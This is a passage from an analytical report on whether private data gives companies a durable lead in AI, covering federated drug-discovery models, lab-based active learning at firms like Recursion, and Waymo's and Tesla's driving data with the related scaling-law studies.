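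All ten companies got better models by training together than they could train alone, but the gains were small. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) reports that the shared models were typically 4 percent better at classifying molecules as active or inactive, and 2 percent better at estimating how active a molecule is. The range of molecules for which a model could give confident predictions grew by 10 percent.

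The paper plots these gains as a share of the gap between the score of a company's own model and a perfect score, so a 4 percent gain raises a score of 0.60 out of 1 to about 0.616.

If the ten companies had contributed equally, pooling would have given each one ten times as much data and reduced its error by 4 percent. On the learning curve error = a × D^(−b), where D is the amount of data, b would be about 0.02, so a bigger archive would barely improve a company's model. The companies did not contribute equally, so this estimate is rough, but no plausible correction would make the curve steep.

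### The OpenFold3 result

According to Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data*, AbbVie, Astex Pharmaceuticals, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda fine-tuned OpenFold3 on 20,167 private structures, roughly tripling the drug-relevant structures available for training. They held out another 1,056 private structures for testing. Going from the first federated run to the finished model took less than ten weeks.

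The team scored the models in two ways. An interface counts as good if the predicted distances between ligand and protein atoms score at least 0.8 for agreement with the experiment, on a scale from 0 to 1. A pose counts as correct if the ligand lies within 2 ångströms of its true position once the binding sites are aligned. The table shows the share of the 1,056 structures on which each model's top-ranked prediction passed.

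| Model | Good interface | Correct pose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFold3 before fine-tuning | 35.6% | 28.9% |
| Average public model | 38.4% | 32.2% |
| Boltz-2, the best public model tested | 40.9% | 36.5% |
| Federated model | 52.1% | 46.8% |

The federated model led Boltz-2 by about 11 percentage points on interfaces and 10 on poses. It also beat every model that a single company had fine-tuned on its own data. On 443 multi-protein complexes, it predicted 62.6 percent of the interfaces between proteins well, compared with around 40 percent for public models, although the team had not trained it for this task.

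The table also shows how much public benchmarks overstate these models' accuracy. Boltz-2 does about as well as AlphaFold 3 on PoseBusters, but it correctly places just over a third of the ligands from real drug programmes. Even the federated model gets more than half of the poses wrong.

A chemist using such a model needs to know which half to trust, and the models' confidence scores are a poor guide. Across the seven models that Broster and colleagues studied, picking the pose with the highest confidence score succeeded 60.4 percent of the time, against 58.6 percent for picking at random. They did better, without any new data, by running a model 25 times and checking how closely its answers agreed. Given one right and one wrong prediction, agreement ranks the right one higher about 87 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the confidence score.

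### How well the result holds up

The federated model might have improved only because its training included the newest public structures, which were not in OpenFold3's training data before fine-tuning. To check this, the team trained a control model from the same version of OpenFold3 on public structures up to 19 November 2025, without any private ones. The control scored clearly lower than the federated model, which is the best evidence that the private structures made the difference.

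The held-out structures came from the same five companies that supplied the training data. This is the right test for those companies, because they want a model that works on their own projects, but it is weaker evidence of how well the model would work for anyone else. Chemists at one company tend to return to the same protein families and chemical building blocks, so even an unseen project may resemble the company's earlier work. The companies reduced one version of this problem by holding out projects that were unlikely to appear in the other companies' training sets.

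The win over the single-company models has a similar weakness if each of those models was tested on structures from all five companies. A model tuned on AbbVie's data has had no chance to learn the habits of Takeda's chemists, so AbbVie would learn more from a comparison on its own structures alone.

网易 points out that the team had not tested the model on public benchmarks or compared it with the newest models. Nobody outside the consortium can therefore say how it compares with the best systems.

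Apheris organised the project, published the scores and sells the platform, and its marketing includes the slogan "It's the data, not the architecture". Some outside support comes from Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2 and runs a company called Boltz. He said his team had also seen clear improvements when it fine-tuned models on drug companies' private data. His company does this work with drug companies, so he has an interest in its success, but he has little reason to overstate the performance of a model that beat his own.

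### Why did OpenFold3 gain more than MELLODDY?

NetEase attributes the difference to a better underlying model, more mature engineering and improvements in the federated training method. These probably helped, but much of the difference comes from what each project compared.

MELLODDY compared the shared model with models that each company had trained on its own archive, so its 4 percent improvement measures what other companies' data adds for a company that already has plenty. The OpenFold3 project's lead of 10 to 11 points is over public models, which had no private data. The closest equivalent to MELLODDY's figure is the project's margin over the models fine-tuned on one company's data, which is probably smaller than 10 points because those models had already gained something from private structures.

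The two projects were also at different points on the learning curve. MELLODDY's members held an average of 260 million data points each before they joined, while only about 10,600 public structures contained a drug. The federated model had about three times as many drug-relevant structures to learn from as Boltz-2, and it failed on 19 percent fewer interfaces and 16 percent fewer poses. If the extra data caused the whole difference, b is a little under 0.2, roughly ten times MELLODDY's value. This estimate is crude because it compares two different models, and fine-tuning on the members' own kind of molecule may have made the curve look steeper than it is.

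A model probably also learns more from a structure than from an assay result. Distances between atoms are comparable across laboratories, but assay results depend on the protocol, cells and equipment, so one company's results partly reflect conditions that are irrelevant to another company's model. MELLODDY's fingerprints also described only the molecule, whereas a co-folding model takes the protein as input too, so it can apply what it learned about one protein's pocket to similar pockets in other proteins.

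The consortium's next project, AISB Bind, should help to separate these explanations. AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson are training a shared model to predict how tightly small molecules bind, using structures, binding measurements and screening results. The binding measurements and screening results are similar to the records MELLODDY used. A large gain would suggest that MELLODDY's simple model limited its results, while a small gain would suggest that the data did.

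Even on the steeper curve, pooling has limits. 网易 reports an industry estimate that drug companies together may hold more structures than the Protein Data Bank. If a federated model could train on 240,000 private structures and b stayed at 0.2, it would still get more than a third of poses wrong.

### The dispute over IsoDDE

On 10 February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a London drug discovery company spun off from Google DeepMind, released a 27-page report on its IsoDDE system. According to the report, IsoDDE predicts binding strength better than Boltz-2 and the slow physics-based calculations that chemists usually rely on. Isomorphic also claims the best results so far in predicting how antibodies attach to their targets. It has kept the system private and published little about how it works.

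In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, AlQuraishi was most impressed by Isomorphic's predictions for molecules very unlike those in the training data, where Runs N' Poses shows that models struggle. He thought Isomorphic must have done something "pretty novel", but said nobody outside the company knew the details.

Diego del Alamo, a computational structural biologist at Takeda, suggested that private data might explain IsoDDE's results. He said Isomorphic had made extensive efforts to work with drug companies and perhaps gain access to their structures, so outsiders could not tell how much the extra data contributed. Isomorphic has deals with Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis. Max Jaderberg, its president, attributed the system's performance to computing power, data and algorithms together. He also said the company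 had built other versions of IsoDDE using different data sources, for purposes including its work with partners. His colleague Michael Schaarschmidt said the company's data strategy covered public data, synthetic data and sources it would try to license.

Corso doubted that private data had been essential, citing his own team's gains and saying there were "a lot of improvements we can make with the data that are out there". His later remark about fine-tuning is consistent with this, because private structures can improve a model while better methods get more out of public ones.

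The remarks don't establish how much private data the reported version of IsoDDE used. Isomorphic could settle this by training the system with and without its private sources, as the OpenFold3 team did with its control model, but it has no commercial reason to publish the result. Either way, a rival may be able to catch up without an archive. If Corso is right, better methods substitute for private data. Open models have already made progress on predicting how proteins interact, as Scientific American later noted in *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins*.

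### What a rival would need

The companies that take part in an AISB project own the resulting model, and in 2025 the consortium had no plans to let anyone else use it. The five members of the OpenFold3 project have a lead over companies that were not involved, but not over one another, because they all received the same model. A member can get ahead of the others only by fine-tuning that model further on its own structures.

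A large drug company outside the consortium could probably close that gap quickly. Training on 80 chips for 30 days would take 57,600 chip-hours and cost about $230,000 at a rental price of $4 per chip-hour. The company would also need its own archive and several willing partners, and negotiating with them might take longer than the training. It could also apply to join the consortium, which is recruiting.

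A biotechnology start-up has no archive to trade, so it would have to solve about 20,000 structures itself to match the training set. Public projects may eventually help. The British government funds OpenBind, which aims to publish more than 500,000 structures in five years, but its first release contained 717 (Colbert, 2026, *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*).

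The start-up may need far fewer than 20,000 structures if it is working on one protein. Apheris' *Co-folding models that hold up on your targets* describes fine-tuning OpenFold3 on ten structures of a human enzyme called phosphodiesterase 10. The model had placed the ligand badly, but after fine-tuning it recovered the right pose and scored better on 17 other structures of the enzyme that it had not seen. The training took 20 hours on one chip and cost less than $100. This is a single example from a company that sells the service, but it suggests that a big archive matters most at the start of a project, when a team has no structures of its own protein, and that the team can make up some of the difference itself once it has solved ten or so.

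Eli Lilly also uses its archive to obtain new data. Since September 2025 it has given small biotechnology companies free access to 18 models trained on $1 billion worth of its proprietary data. In return, the companies contribute data from experiments they pay for, which Lilly uses to improve the models.

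## Do companies that run their own laboratories pull ahead?

A drug company's archive holds whatever its chemists had reason to test. It may contain thousands of close variants of one successful molecule and almost nothing on the chemistry a model predicts worst. A company with a working laboratory can look for those gaps and run experiments to fill them. Several companies have built their plans on this ability. Recursion (2026), for example, told investors in August that it checks every prediction by experiment and feeds every result back into its models.

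### Designing, making, testing and retraining

A model proposes candidates, such as molecules that should bind to a protein. Chemists or robots make a few of them and measure what they do. The developer adds the results, including the failures, to the training data and updates the model, which then proposes the next batch. Drug chemists have followed a similar cycle for decades, but they learned from the results themselves instead of retraining a model.

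An experiment improves a model most when it covers cases where the model's predictions are most uncertain. Choosing experiments on that basis is called active learning, and it can make a large difference.

Suppose a company wants to know how tightly 1,000 untested molecules bind to a protein, and it can afford ten tests. The molecules belong to ten chemical families of 100 each. The company's archive holds 162 earlier tests, 20 from each of eight families and one from each of the other two. A simple model predicts that every molecule binds as strongly as the average of the tested members of its family. If binding strength has a variance of 1 within each family, the expected squared error in an average of n tests is 1/n. That is 0.05 for a family with 20 tests and 1 for a family with one, so the mean over the ten families is (8 × 0.05 + 2 × 1)/10 = 0.24.

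| What the company adds | Tests per familiar family | Tests per unfamiliar family | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 1 | 0.240 |
| 10 tests, one in each family | 21 | 2 | 0.138 |
| 10 tests, all in the two unfamiliar families | 20 | 6 | 0.073 |
| 40 tests, four in each family | 24 | 5 | 0.073 |
| 368 tests in the archive's old proportions | about 65 | about 3.3 | 0.073 |

Ten well-chosen tests do as much for this model as 40 spread evenly, or as more than tripling the archive without changing its balance.

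A company that runs experiments to improve its model also wants a good drug, and the two aims can conflict. Suppose it needs a molecule with a binding strength of 9, on a scale where each extra point means ten times tighter binding. One familiar family of molecules averages 7, while the only test from an unfamiliar family gave 6.5. A chemist who follows the highest prediction will pick the familiar family. But the model's predictions are much less certain for the unfamiliar one, and if the uncertainties follow a bell curve, an untested member of that family has a 3.9 percent chance of reaching 9, against 2.5 percent for the familiar family. Testing the unfamiliar family is therefore better for both the drug search and the model. If its first test had given 5, choosing it would have been better only for the model.

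The benefit of choosing tests well shrinks quickly. Ten more tests in the same two families would lower the error by about 0.015, compared with 0.167 for the first ten. Choosing well also requires a model that can identify where its predictions are uncertain. In the example this only takes counting, but real models have to estimate their uncertainty, and they can be bad at it. With co-folding models, which predict how drugs fit into proteins, picking the most confident answer worked hardly better than picking at random.

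The selection method is an algorithm, so rivals can use it too. A company with a laboratory has an advantage only if it completes the cycle faster, more cheaply or more reliably than a rival that pays someone else to run the tests.

### Recursion's record

Recursion, which started in 2013, has the longest record among companies built around this cycle. Its laboratories grow human cells, switch off one gene at a time or add a drug, and photograph the result. A model compares the images. If switching off a gene makes cells look diseased and a drug makes them look healthy again, the drug might treat an illness caused by losing that gene. The photographs form part of Recursion's 50-petabyte collection. One map of microglia, the brain's immune cells, contains about 46 million images.

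The most advanced result of this approach is REC-4881, a drug for familial adenomatous polyposis. People with this inherited disease grow large numbers of polyps in the bowel and will almost certainly develop colorectal cancer unless doctors intervene. No drug is approved for it. Recursion used its images to link the loss of APC, the gene mutated in the disease, to MEK1/2 inhibitors, the class of drugs that includes REC-4881.

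Recursion (2026) reported in its annual results that nine of the 12 patients it could evaluate had fewer or smaller polyps after 12 weeks on the drug, with a median reduction of 43 percent. Twelve weeks after stopping the drug, nine of 11 patients still had a lower polyp burden than at the start. About 16 percent of patients had a severe side effect. Buntz (2025) emphasized in *Recursion’s AI-selected MEK drug cuts FAP polyp burden in small trial* that there were few evaluable patients and that all of them were older. With so few patients, the true response rate could plausibly be anywhere between 43 and 95 percent. The trial also had no control group, so Recursion used records of other patients to show how the disease usually develops.

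Griffith (2026), in *Recursion Secures FDA Alignment on Phase 3 Design for AI-Discovered FAP Drug*, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration agreed in November 2026 on the design of a final trial, planned to start in the second half of 2027. The drug is "AI-discovered" in the sense that the idea of using it for FAP came from Recursion's data. The drug company Takeda had already made the molecule, and Recursion licensed it.

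Other programmes did not get this far. In May 2025 Recursion dropped three drugs in trials for a blood vessel disorder of the brain, an inherited tumour disease and a bowel infection. The first of these, REC-994, had been its flagship. Brain scans in an early trial had shown signs of a possible improvement, but the effect did not last with longer follow-up. The remaining drugs in trials are at an early stage. Recursion (2026) reported in May that its cancer drug REC-1245 had caused no side effects severe enough to limit the dose, and it expects first results from two others in 2027.

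Recursion also says it designs molecules efficiently, with its advanced candidates taking about 330 compounds and 17 months each, compared with industry averages of more than 2,500 compounds and 42 months. The company supplied both sets of figures, and its targets may have been easier than average. The image collection also cannot explain all of this efficiency, because REC-617, which needed only 136 compounds, came from Exscientia, a British molecular design firm that merged with Recursion in November 2024.

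Large drug companies have paid for the data, which is some evidence of its value. Roche and its subsidiary Genentech have accepted six of Recursion's cell maps. According to Recursion (2026), Genentech chose the first drug target from the neuroscience maps in August 2026, about two years after accepting the map of neurons. The target first had to pass several rounds of laboratory checks. But Recursion had accumulated losses of $2.3 billion by June 2026, and it has no approved drug. After 13 years, its lead over conventional drug companies is still too uncertain to measure or to call durable.

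### Insitro and a public-data alternative

Insitro, which the machine learning researcher Daphne Koller founded in 2018, also grows human cells to generate training data. Bristol Myers Squibb hired insitro in 2020 to look for treatments for the nerve disease ALS, and in late 2024 insitro announced that Bristol Myers Squibb had selected one of its targets. As with Genentech and Recursion, an experienced buyer judged the finding worth pursuing, but no patient had yet taken a drug based on it. At least one AI-selected ALS drug candidate, Verge Genomics' VRG50635, has already failed to get past an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*).

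FutureHouse, a non-profit in San Francisco, has its own laboratory but trained its chemistry reasoning model mainly on public data. White (2026), in *Automating Scientific Discovery at Scale*, reports that three-quarters of the 577,790 training problems came from two public databases, ChEMBL and COCONUT. The model was trained by reinforcement learning, with software scoring most of its answers. White, who co-founded FutureHouse and its commercial spin-off Edison Scientific, says this stage of training needs expert knowledge but only small amounts of data and computing power.

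The same breakdown shows where public data runs short. About 5,100 problems, less than 1 percent of the total, concern whether a molecule reaches the brain, how the body processes it, what dose is lethal or which human receptors it binds. Most of the rest concern the structure of molecules, which software can check without an experiment. In the largest task, changing a molecule to make it more or less soluble, the score depends on another model's prediction of solubility. A rival can copy this approach cheaply, but a model trained this way learns little about what happens inside a patient.

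Private laboratories do not dominate scientific AI as a whole. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that most AI models for science come from academic and government institutions, and that the clearest breakthroughs cluster in fields that already had good data infrastructure, such as structural biology, where much of the data is public. Computing power also matters less than it does for chatbots, at least in parts of biology. For example, GPN-Star, a genomics model with 200 million parameters, outperformed one with 40 billion.

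### Why better predictions are not yet better drugs

A drug must pass three phases of human trials before approval. Phase 1 tests mainly safety in a small group, Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase 3 tests it in enough patients to convince regulators. Bilodeau cites estimates that developing one drug can cost $2.6 billion and take up to 15 years. Few AI-discovered drugs have entered trials, and those that have tend to do better than usual in Phase 1, though they may not keep that advantage in later phases. Better prediction of chemical properties could plausibly make a molecule safer without making it effective, since a safe drug can still act on the wrong target.

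David Shaywitz, Andreas Bender and others modelled equal improvements at different stages of drug development and found that better odds of clinical success, especially around Phase 2, helped most. Yet much AI work concentrates on finding molecules that bind, because binding data is plentiful, Shaywitz writes in Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026). AI does well when it has enough relevant observations, a clear objective and feedback that is fast, cheap and trustworthy. Binding tests nearly meet those conditions, while trials of whether a drug helps patients meet almost none of them.

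The cycle of designing and testing therefore works well in the laboratory but is very slow in human trials. Recursion's robots can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, but the company had only five programmes in human trials at the start of 2026. Even if private data raised the chance of success in Phase 2 from 30 to 50 percent, a very large improvement, a company would need around 45 completed Phase 2 trials to have a good chance of showing that the improvement was real. At a few trials a year, that would take more than a decade.

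Slow clinical trials might protect a leader, because a rival would also have to wait for patients. But they slow the leader's learning just as much, and five trial results are not many to learn from. A company could also get better at choosing targets without being able to prove it to investors or partners, which would make it harder to pay for the next round.

### What the newer laboratories have published

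To show that its own experiments gave it a lead, a company would have to compare a model trained on their data with an otherwise comparable model trained without it. Lila Sciences claims to hold trillions of tokens, but the size of a corpus does not show how much its measurements improve a model.

Periodic Labs has come closer to showing an advantage by reporting that its Neon model beat GPT-6 Astra at reading X-ray diffraction patterns. But the test was Periodic's own and compared a specialised model with a general one. A better test would compare Neon with the same starting model fine-tuned on public diffraction patterns, because any remaining gap would come more from Periodic's measurements than from specialising.

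The A-Lab's trouble shows that Periodic has picked an important step to improve, the reading of X-ray diffraction patterns. The Berkeley laboratory chose its targets partly with stability calculations from Google DeepMind, and it originally reported in a 2023 paper that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Critics focused on how its software had read the X-ray patterns. If a laboratory misidentifies what it has made, the cycle feeds the mistake back into the model, and running more experiments makes the problem worse. A model that reads diffraction patterns reliably would help any automated materials laboratory, including a rival's.

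OpenAI connected GPT-5 to the automated laboratory of Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, to find a cheaper way to make a protein outside living cells. GPT-5 proposed reaction mixtures, Ginkgo's machines ran them, and the results went back to the model for the next round. In February 2026 the companies reported that six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures had cut the cost of making the protein by 40 percent compared with the best previous method. They optimised the process for one fluorescent protein, so the saving may not carry over to others. GPT-5 read the results as part of its prompt, so the companies did not need to retrain it between rounds. A better general model could therefore take over the task without special training.

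### Does private evidence matter more than reasoning?

AI systems in drug research now commonly draw on private records when answering questions, rather than during training. Benchling sells software in which laboratories store their experimental data. Its head of AI agents, Nicholas Larus-Stone, said that answers improve greatly when an agent first retrieves relevant records (Dogum, 2026, *Datapoints Summit 2026 Highlights*). He also described scientists who found the agent's experimental ideas new and worth trying. However, on Benchling's own test of improving laboratory protocols, the best model scored only about 59 percent, and most scored in the 40s.

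Wang (2026), in *AI Scientists Are Only as Good as Their Evidence*, tried to separate the value of private evidence from that of better reasoning. AI agents judged whether a drug idea, defined by its target, type of molecule and disease, was worth pursuing. The 13 ideas included some in crowded markets, some open opportunities and one type of trap in which an antibody would have to reach a target inside the cell. Each agent attempted each idea two or three times, and all of them used Claude Opus 4.8 with the same time budget.

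One agent had only web search. Another also had public databases of trials and research, a detailed scoring method and a review step that looked for weaknesses in its argument. The last had all of this and a private database of drug programmes, trials and deals compiled by the company Noah AI. The table shows the share of competing programmes each agent found by itself, the share of its recommendations within the range experts thought acceptable, and its average quality score from three AI judges.

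| Measure | Web search | Plus public tools and method | Plus private database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing programmes found | 26% | 23% | 93% |
| Acceptable recommendations | 78% | 89% | 89% |
| Quality of the report, out of 10 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.7 |

With the private database, the agent knew much more about the competition, but its recommendations were not acceptable more often. The scoring method did improve the recommendations. With web search alone, the agent rejected both open opportunities every time because it could not distinguish them from crowded markets. With the scoring method, it got half of those cases right, and adding private data did not raise that share.

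Wang argues that an agent that sees only a quarter of the competition cannot make a good decision, however sound its reasoning. His preferred measure multiplies report quality by the share of competitors found, which gives the agent with private data 7.4 and the others 1.8 and 2.6. This measure assumes his conclusion that the missing competitors matter. The agents' recommendations should show whether they do, but provide little evidence.

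A more basic problem with the coverage figures is that Wang's team drafted the list of competitors from the same family of private databases that the third agent could search. Experts then checked and extended the list, but the agent still had access to much of the information used to score it. Wang acknowledges this and says the list is not a measure of all real competitors. The AI judges also saw facts about each case, so their scores were not fully independent of the list. Thirteen ideas are too few to support firm conclusions, and Wang works for Noah AI, which benefits if private data matters most.

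The study also provides less evidence about experiments than its title suggests. Noah AI builds its database by monitoring journals, conferences, news and more than 50,000 company websites, then organising the information, most of which is public. A rival could rebuild the database without a laboratory, and better web-searching agents may eventually do so at low cost. Web search alone already found 81 percent of the deals.

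### Can rivals hire a laboratory?

Many laboratory measurements are for sale. Ginkgo's Datapoints business produces data for drug companies and AI developers, and contract laboratories have long run binding tests and screens to order. Recursion also makes maps for Roche and Genentech, and received $30 million for each of the two neuroscience maps. For the microglia map, that comes to about 65 cents an image, although the payment also covered expertise and access, and may not reflect what the images cost to make. At this price, a large drug company could buy a map for far less than it would cost to build a company like Recursion.

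Recursion also spent $49.9 million in 2025 on patient records from Tempus, a supplier of clinical and molecular data on people with cancer. Laboratory robots cannot generate such records, so Recursion depends on another company for the data most directly tied to patients, even though it runs one of the largest automated laboratories in the industry. Tempus can also supply Recursion's competitors.

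Running a laboratory still has advantages that are hard to buy, such as consistency. The Timmerman Report article notes that the same experiment can give different answers in different laboratories. A company that pools results from five contractors may be training its model partly on the differences between them. Recursion can grow its own cells and keep conditions constant for years. A rival could get much the same benefit by staying with one contractor with enough capacity.

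Speed may matter more. If a round of experiments takes two weeks in-house and eight weeks through a contractor, the owner can complete 26 rounds a year and its rival only six. The rival can partly compensate by ordering more tests in each round. In the example of the ten chemical families, 40 tests spread evenly were as informative to the model as ten chosen well, so a rich company can make up for poor choices when each test is cheap. It cannot do so with human trials, where even one extra result may cost tens of millions of dollars.

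Large drug companies already own laboratories and archives, and that has not been enough to put them ahead in AI. Yves Fomekong Nanfack, who leads AI research at Takeda, said at Ginkgo's summit that AI drug developers such as Recursion and Insilico Medicine differ mainly in mindset, because their founders designed them to be driven by AI. Big drug companies, he said, are "just getting into that now". In a securities filing, Recursion (2025) lists among its uncertain plans a shift from using its laboratory to generate data to using it to check results produced by AI. If that works, the company will need fewer experiments for each discovery, and so will any rival with an equally good model.

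## What does the contest between Waymo and Tesla show about driving data?

Fleets of cars, like search engines, produce data as a by-product of everyday use. Tesla and Waymo, both American companies, have collected driving data on a huge scale in very different ways. Tesla sells driver-assistance software to owners of its cars and learns from their trips, while Waymo runs its own robotaxis with nobody at the wheel. Tesla has far more private data, but that has not put it ahead. In October 2026 Waymo was still driving about seven times as many driverless miles a week as Tesla.

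### Supervised miles and driverless miles

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software, or FSD, steers, brakes and follows a route, but the owner has to watch the road and remains legally responsible for the car. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026), a Chinese report on Tesla's results, says active subscriptions reached 1.74 million by the end of September 2026. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) charts the miles customers have driven with the software but gives no exact total. *Tesla FSD Hits 10 Billion Miles*, a blog post from Basenor, which sells Tesla accessories, reports that the count passed 10 billion on 4 May 2026, with 3.76 billion of those miles on city streets. Basenor's *Tesla FSD Now 2x Safer Than Manual Driving Across 12B Miles* reports that Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, was citing 12 billion by the middle of the year.

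Waymo reports on its safety data page that its cars drove 271.3 million "rider-only" miles, meaning miles without a human driver, through June 2026. About 92 million of these were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles and the rest in Austin and Atlanta. Tesla's total of human-supervised miles is about 44 times as large.

Waymo collects a fuller record of each mile than Tesla does. Its cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, whereas Tesla relies on cameras alone. Waymo's records therefore include direct measurements of the position and speed of nearby objects, which Tesla has to estimate from images.

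Tesla also can't see what its software would have done next whenever an owner takes the wheel. Waymo's driverless cars have to handle such situations themselves, so Waymo can see the consequences.

### How far ahead is Waymo?

Waymo averaged 3.90 million rider-only miles a week in the second quarter of 2026, while Tesla's best week up to late October was 558,000, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had just declared that the race "was never a real contest", because Tesla had driven 438,000 miles in Austin in one week without a safety monitor aboard, against Waymo's 406,000. But he was comparing Tesla's latest week in one city with Waymo's weekly average there for April to June, because Waymo publishes its mileage about three months after each quarter ends.

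Tesla's driverless mileage has nevertheless grown very quickly. Tesla reported a total of 380,000 miles as of 22 July (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). The total had passed one million by 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*) and was nearly two million by the end of that month, a distance Waymo drives in about four days.

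On 2 December Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla did not explain whether this included supervised operations or testing before paid rides began. If the claim covers only driverless miles, Tesla drove about 8 million of them in the nine weeks after September, or almost 900,000 a week, and its weekly mileage would have had to keep growing by around 20 percent a week. That is possible, since its Austin mileage had grown 30 percent in one October week, but including supervised rides in the San Francisco Bay Area would also explain the jump.

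### What Waymo learned by scaling up

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Waymo researchers Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested how much a driving model improves as data, model size and computing power grow. They used 447,000 hours of driving, or 5.6 million miles, divided into 30-second clips. Safety drivers drove all of those miles manually.

Given five seconds of history, the model predicts how eight road users will move over the next 11 seconds. Its inputs are the road layout, the traffic lights and the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. The researchers trained 84 models, ranging from 900,000 to 118 million parameters, and measured the loss, which is high when a model gives a low probability to what people actually did. As computing power grew, the lowest loss they could reach followed the curve

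L(C) = aC^b + L∞

where C is the computing power used in training, a and b are fitted constants (b is negative), and L∞ is a floor. This has the same shape as the learning curve for data, with computing power in place of the amount of data.

The researchers also found that, as computing power C increased, the ideal model size grew in proportion to C^0.63 and the ideal number of training examples in proportion to C^0.44. With ten times the computing power, the best choice is a model about 4.3 times as large, trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. A company that doubles its data would need nearly five times the computing power to make the best use of it, so extra data is worth less to a company that cannot also afford the extra computing.

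The best driving models were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computing power, and they needed much more data for their size. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that this is partly because most driving is uneventful, so a model needs many examples to cover less common situations. This makes data look more important for driving than for chatbots. Small models also suit cars, whose onboard computers must react within a fraction of a second.

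To find out whether a lower loss meant better driving, the researchers adapted the models to control a simulated car. They counted a 30-second run as a failure if the car collided or travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. Failures fell as computing power grew, but the researchers warn that their experiments covered too narrow a range to establish a law relating the two.

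The floor L∞ may reflect real uncertainty, such as whether a pedestrian is about to cross. But the researchers think it could also come from the limited size of their dataset, overlapping clips, or simplified scene descriptions. If so, a company with more varied data and better sensors could get below it.

Baniodeh and colleagues also removed the Waymo car's own path from the training data, leaving only the other road users that the car had observed. The model could still predict the Waymo car's path. Ten miles of observed driving were as useful as two or three miles of demonstrations by Waymo's drivers. A rival with too few driving records might therefore make up some of the shortfall by filming traffic. But Waymo's own cars recorded all the traffic in this experiment, which may have made the data unusually useful.

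### Why a better prediction may not mean better driving

Other studies have found that driving performance levels off as data grows. For *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024), Zheng, Yang and colleagues worked with the Chinese carmaker Li Auto to collect about four million clips, or 30,000 hours. They trained a model to plan a path directly from camera and lidar readings, using between 10,000 and four million clips. The average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path fell steadily, in proportion to D^(−0.188), where D is the number of clips, so each doubling of the data cut this error by about 12 percent.

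The researchers then had the models drive in simulations of 100 real scenes. Scores for navigation and efficiency kept rising with more data. Safety and comfort improved quickly at first, but the gains slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 clips. Obedience to traffic rules improved unevenly.

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, found a plateau much earlier. Their model learned to imitate drivers from a public Waymo dataset, and its simulated driving improved little after about 20,000 nine-second scenes, or 50 hours. A second model, which practised in a simulator through reinforcement learning, collided and left the road much less often than the first, although it used no more than 10,000 scenes. The researchers had to leave out scenes with traffic lights and overpasses, so both tasks were easier than real city driving.

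A prediction test replays a recorded drive and compares the model's path with the human driver's. The model's errors don't affect where the car goes next, because the recording keeps putting it back where the human had it. When the model drives, a small error can move the car closer to the kerb, a position that may be rare in its training data, and its next error may be larger.

An average also hides the errors that matter most. Suppose one model is 0.3 metres off in 999 scenes and 20 metres off in the thousandth, because it fails to brake for a stopped lorry. Its average error is 0.32 metres. A second model that is 0.4 metres off in every scene has a higher average error but is probably the safer driver.

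Models trained by imitation can also learn to rely on the wrong cues. When Jeon and colleagues randomly removed surrounding vehicles from the simulation, their models drove worse, even though an emptier road should be easier, apparently because they had come to rely on vehicles that were irrelevant to the task. In near-collisions, the models' internal signals picked up the dangerous vehicle too late, and correcting the models' mistaken predictions made their plans safer.

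Waymo's study disagrees with the other two less than it appears to. Waymo enlarged its models along with the data, an approach its results support, while the other two teams mainly varied the amount of data. Waymo's dataset was also about 15 times as large as Li Auto's, and it counted a car as failing even if it was only slower than the human. Its fitted curves also flattened, but later. Together, the studies support continued gains from more data, but safety is harder to improve than prediction.

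### Why rare events are worth more than ordinary miles

In Li Auto's study, Zheng and colleagues directly tested which miles to collect. They chose two rare situations involving side roads that their model handled badly, and added clips of these situations while keeping the training set at two million clips. Doubling the number of such clips cut the model's error in those situations by 10 to 17 percent, and quadrupling it cut the error by 23 to 33 percent. On their overall curve, doubling the whole dataset would have cut the average error by about 12 percent. A few hundred or a few thousand well-chosen clips therefore helped in a rare situation about as much as two million more ordinary clips would be expected to help driving in general.

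Rare events favor Tesla, because its larger fleet meets more of them. If something happens once every 10 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars would have met it about 27 times by June 2026, while Tesla's customers would have met it about 1,200 times in 12 billion miles. Tesla also has far more crashes to study. Electrek, a news site on electric vehicles, quotes a rate of one major collision per 5.3 million supervised miles from Tesla's safety page. At that rate, 12 billion miles would include about 2,300 major collisions. Waymo's figures imply around 80 rider-only crashes in which an airbag deployed. The definitions differ, but not by enough to explain the gap.

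Tesla doesn't train on all of its fleet's billions of miles, most of which are uneventful. It mainly searches them for useful records of unusual events. Elluswamy described the training data as more than 1,000 lifetimes of driving, with unusual cases deliberately extracted. If a lifetime of driving is about 800,000 miles, 1,000 lifetimes come to 800 million miles, less than a tenth of the fleet's total.

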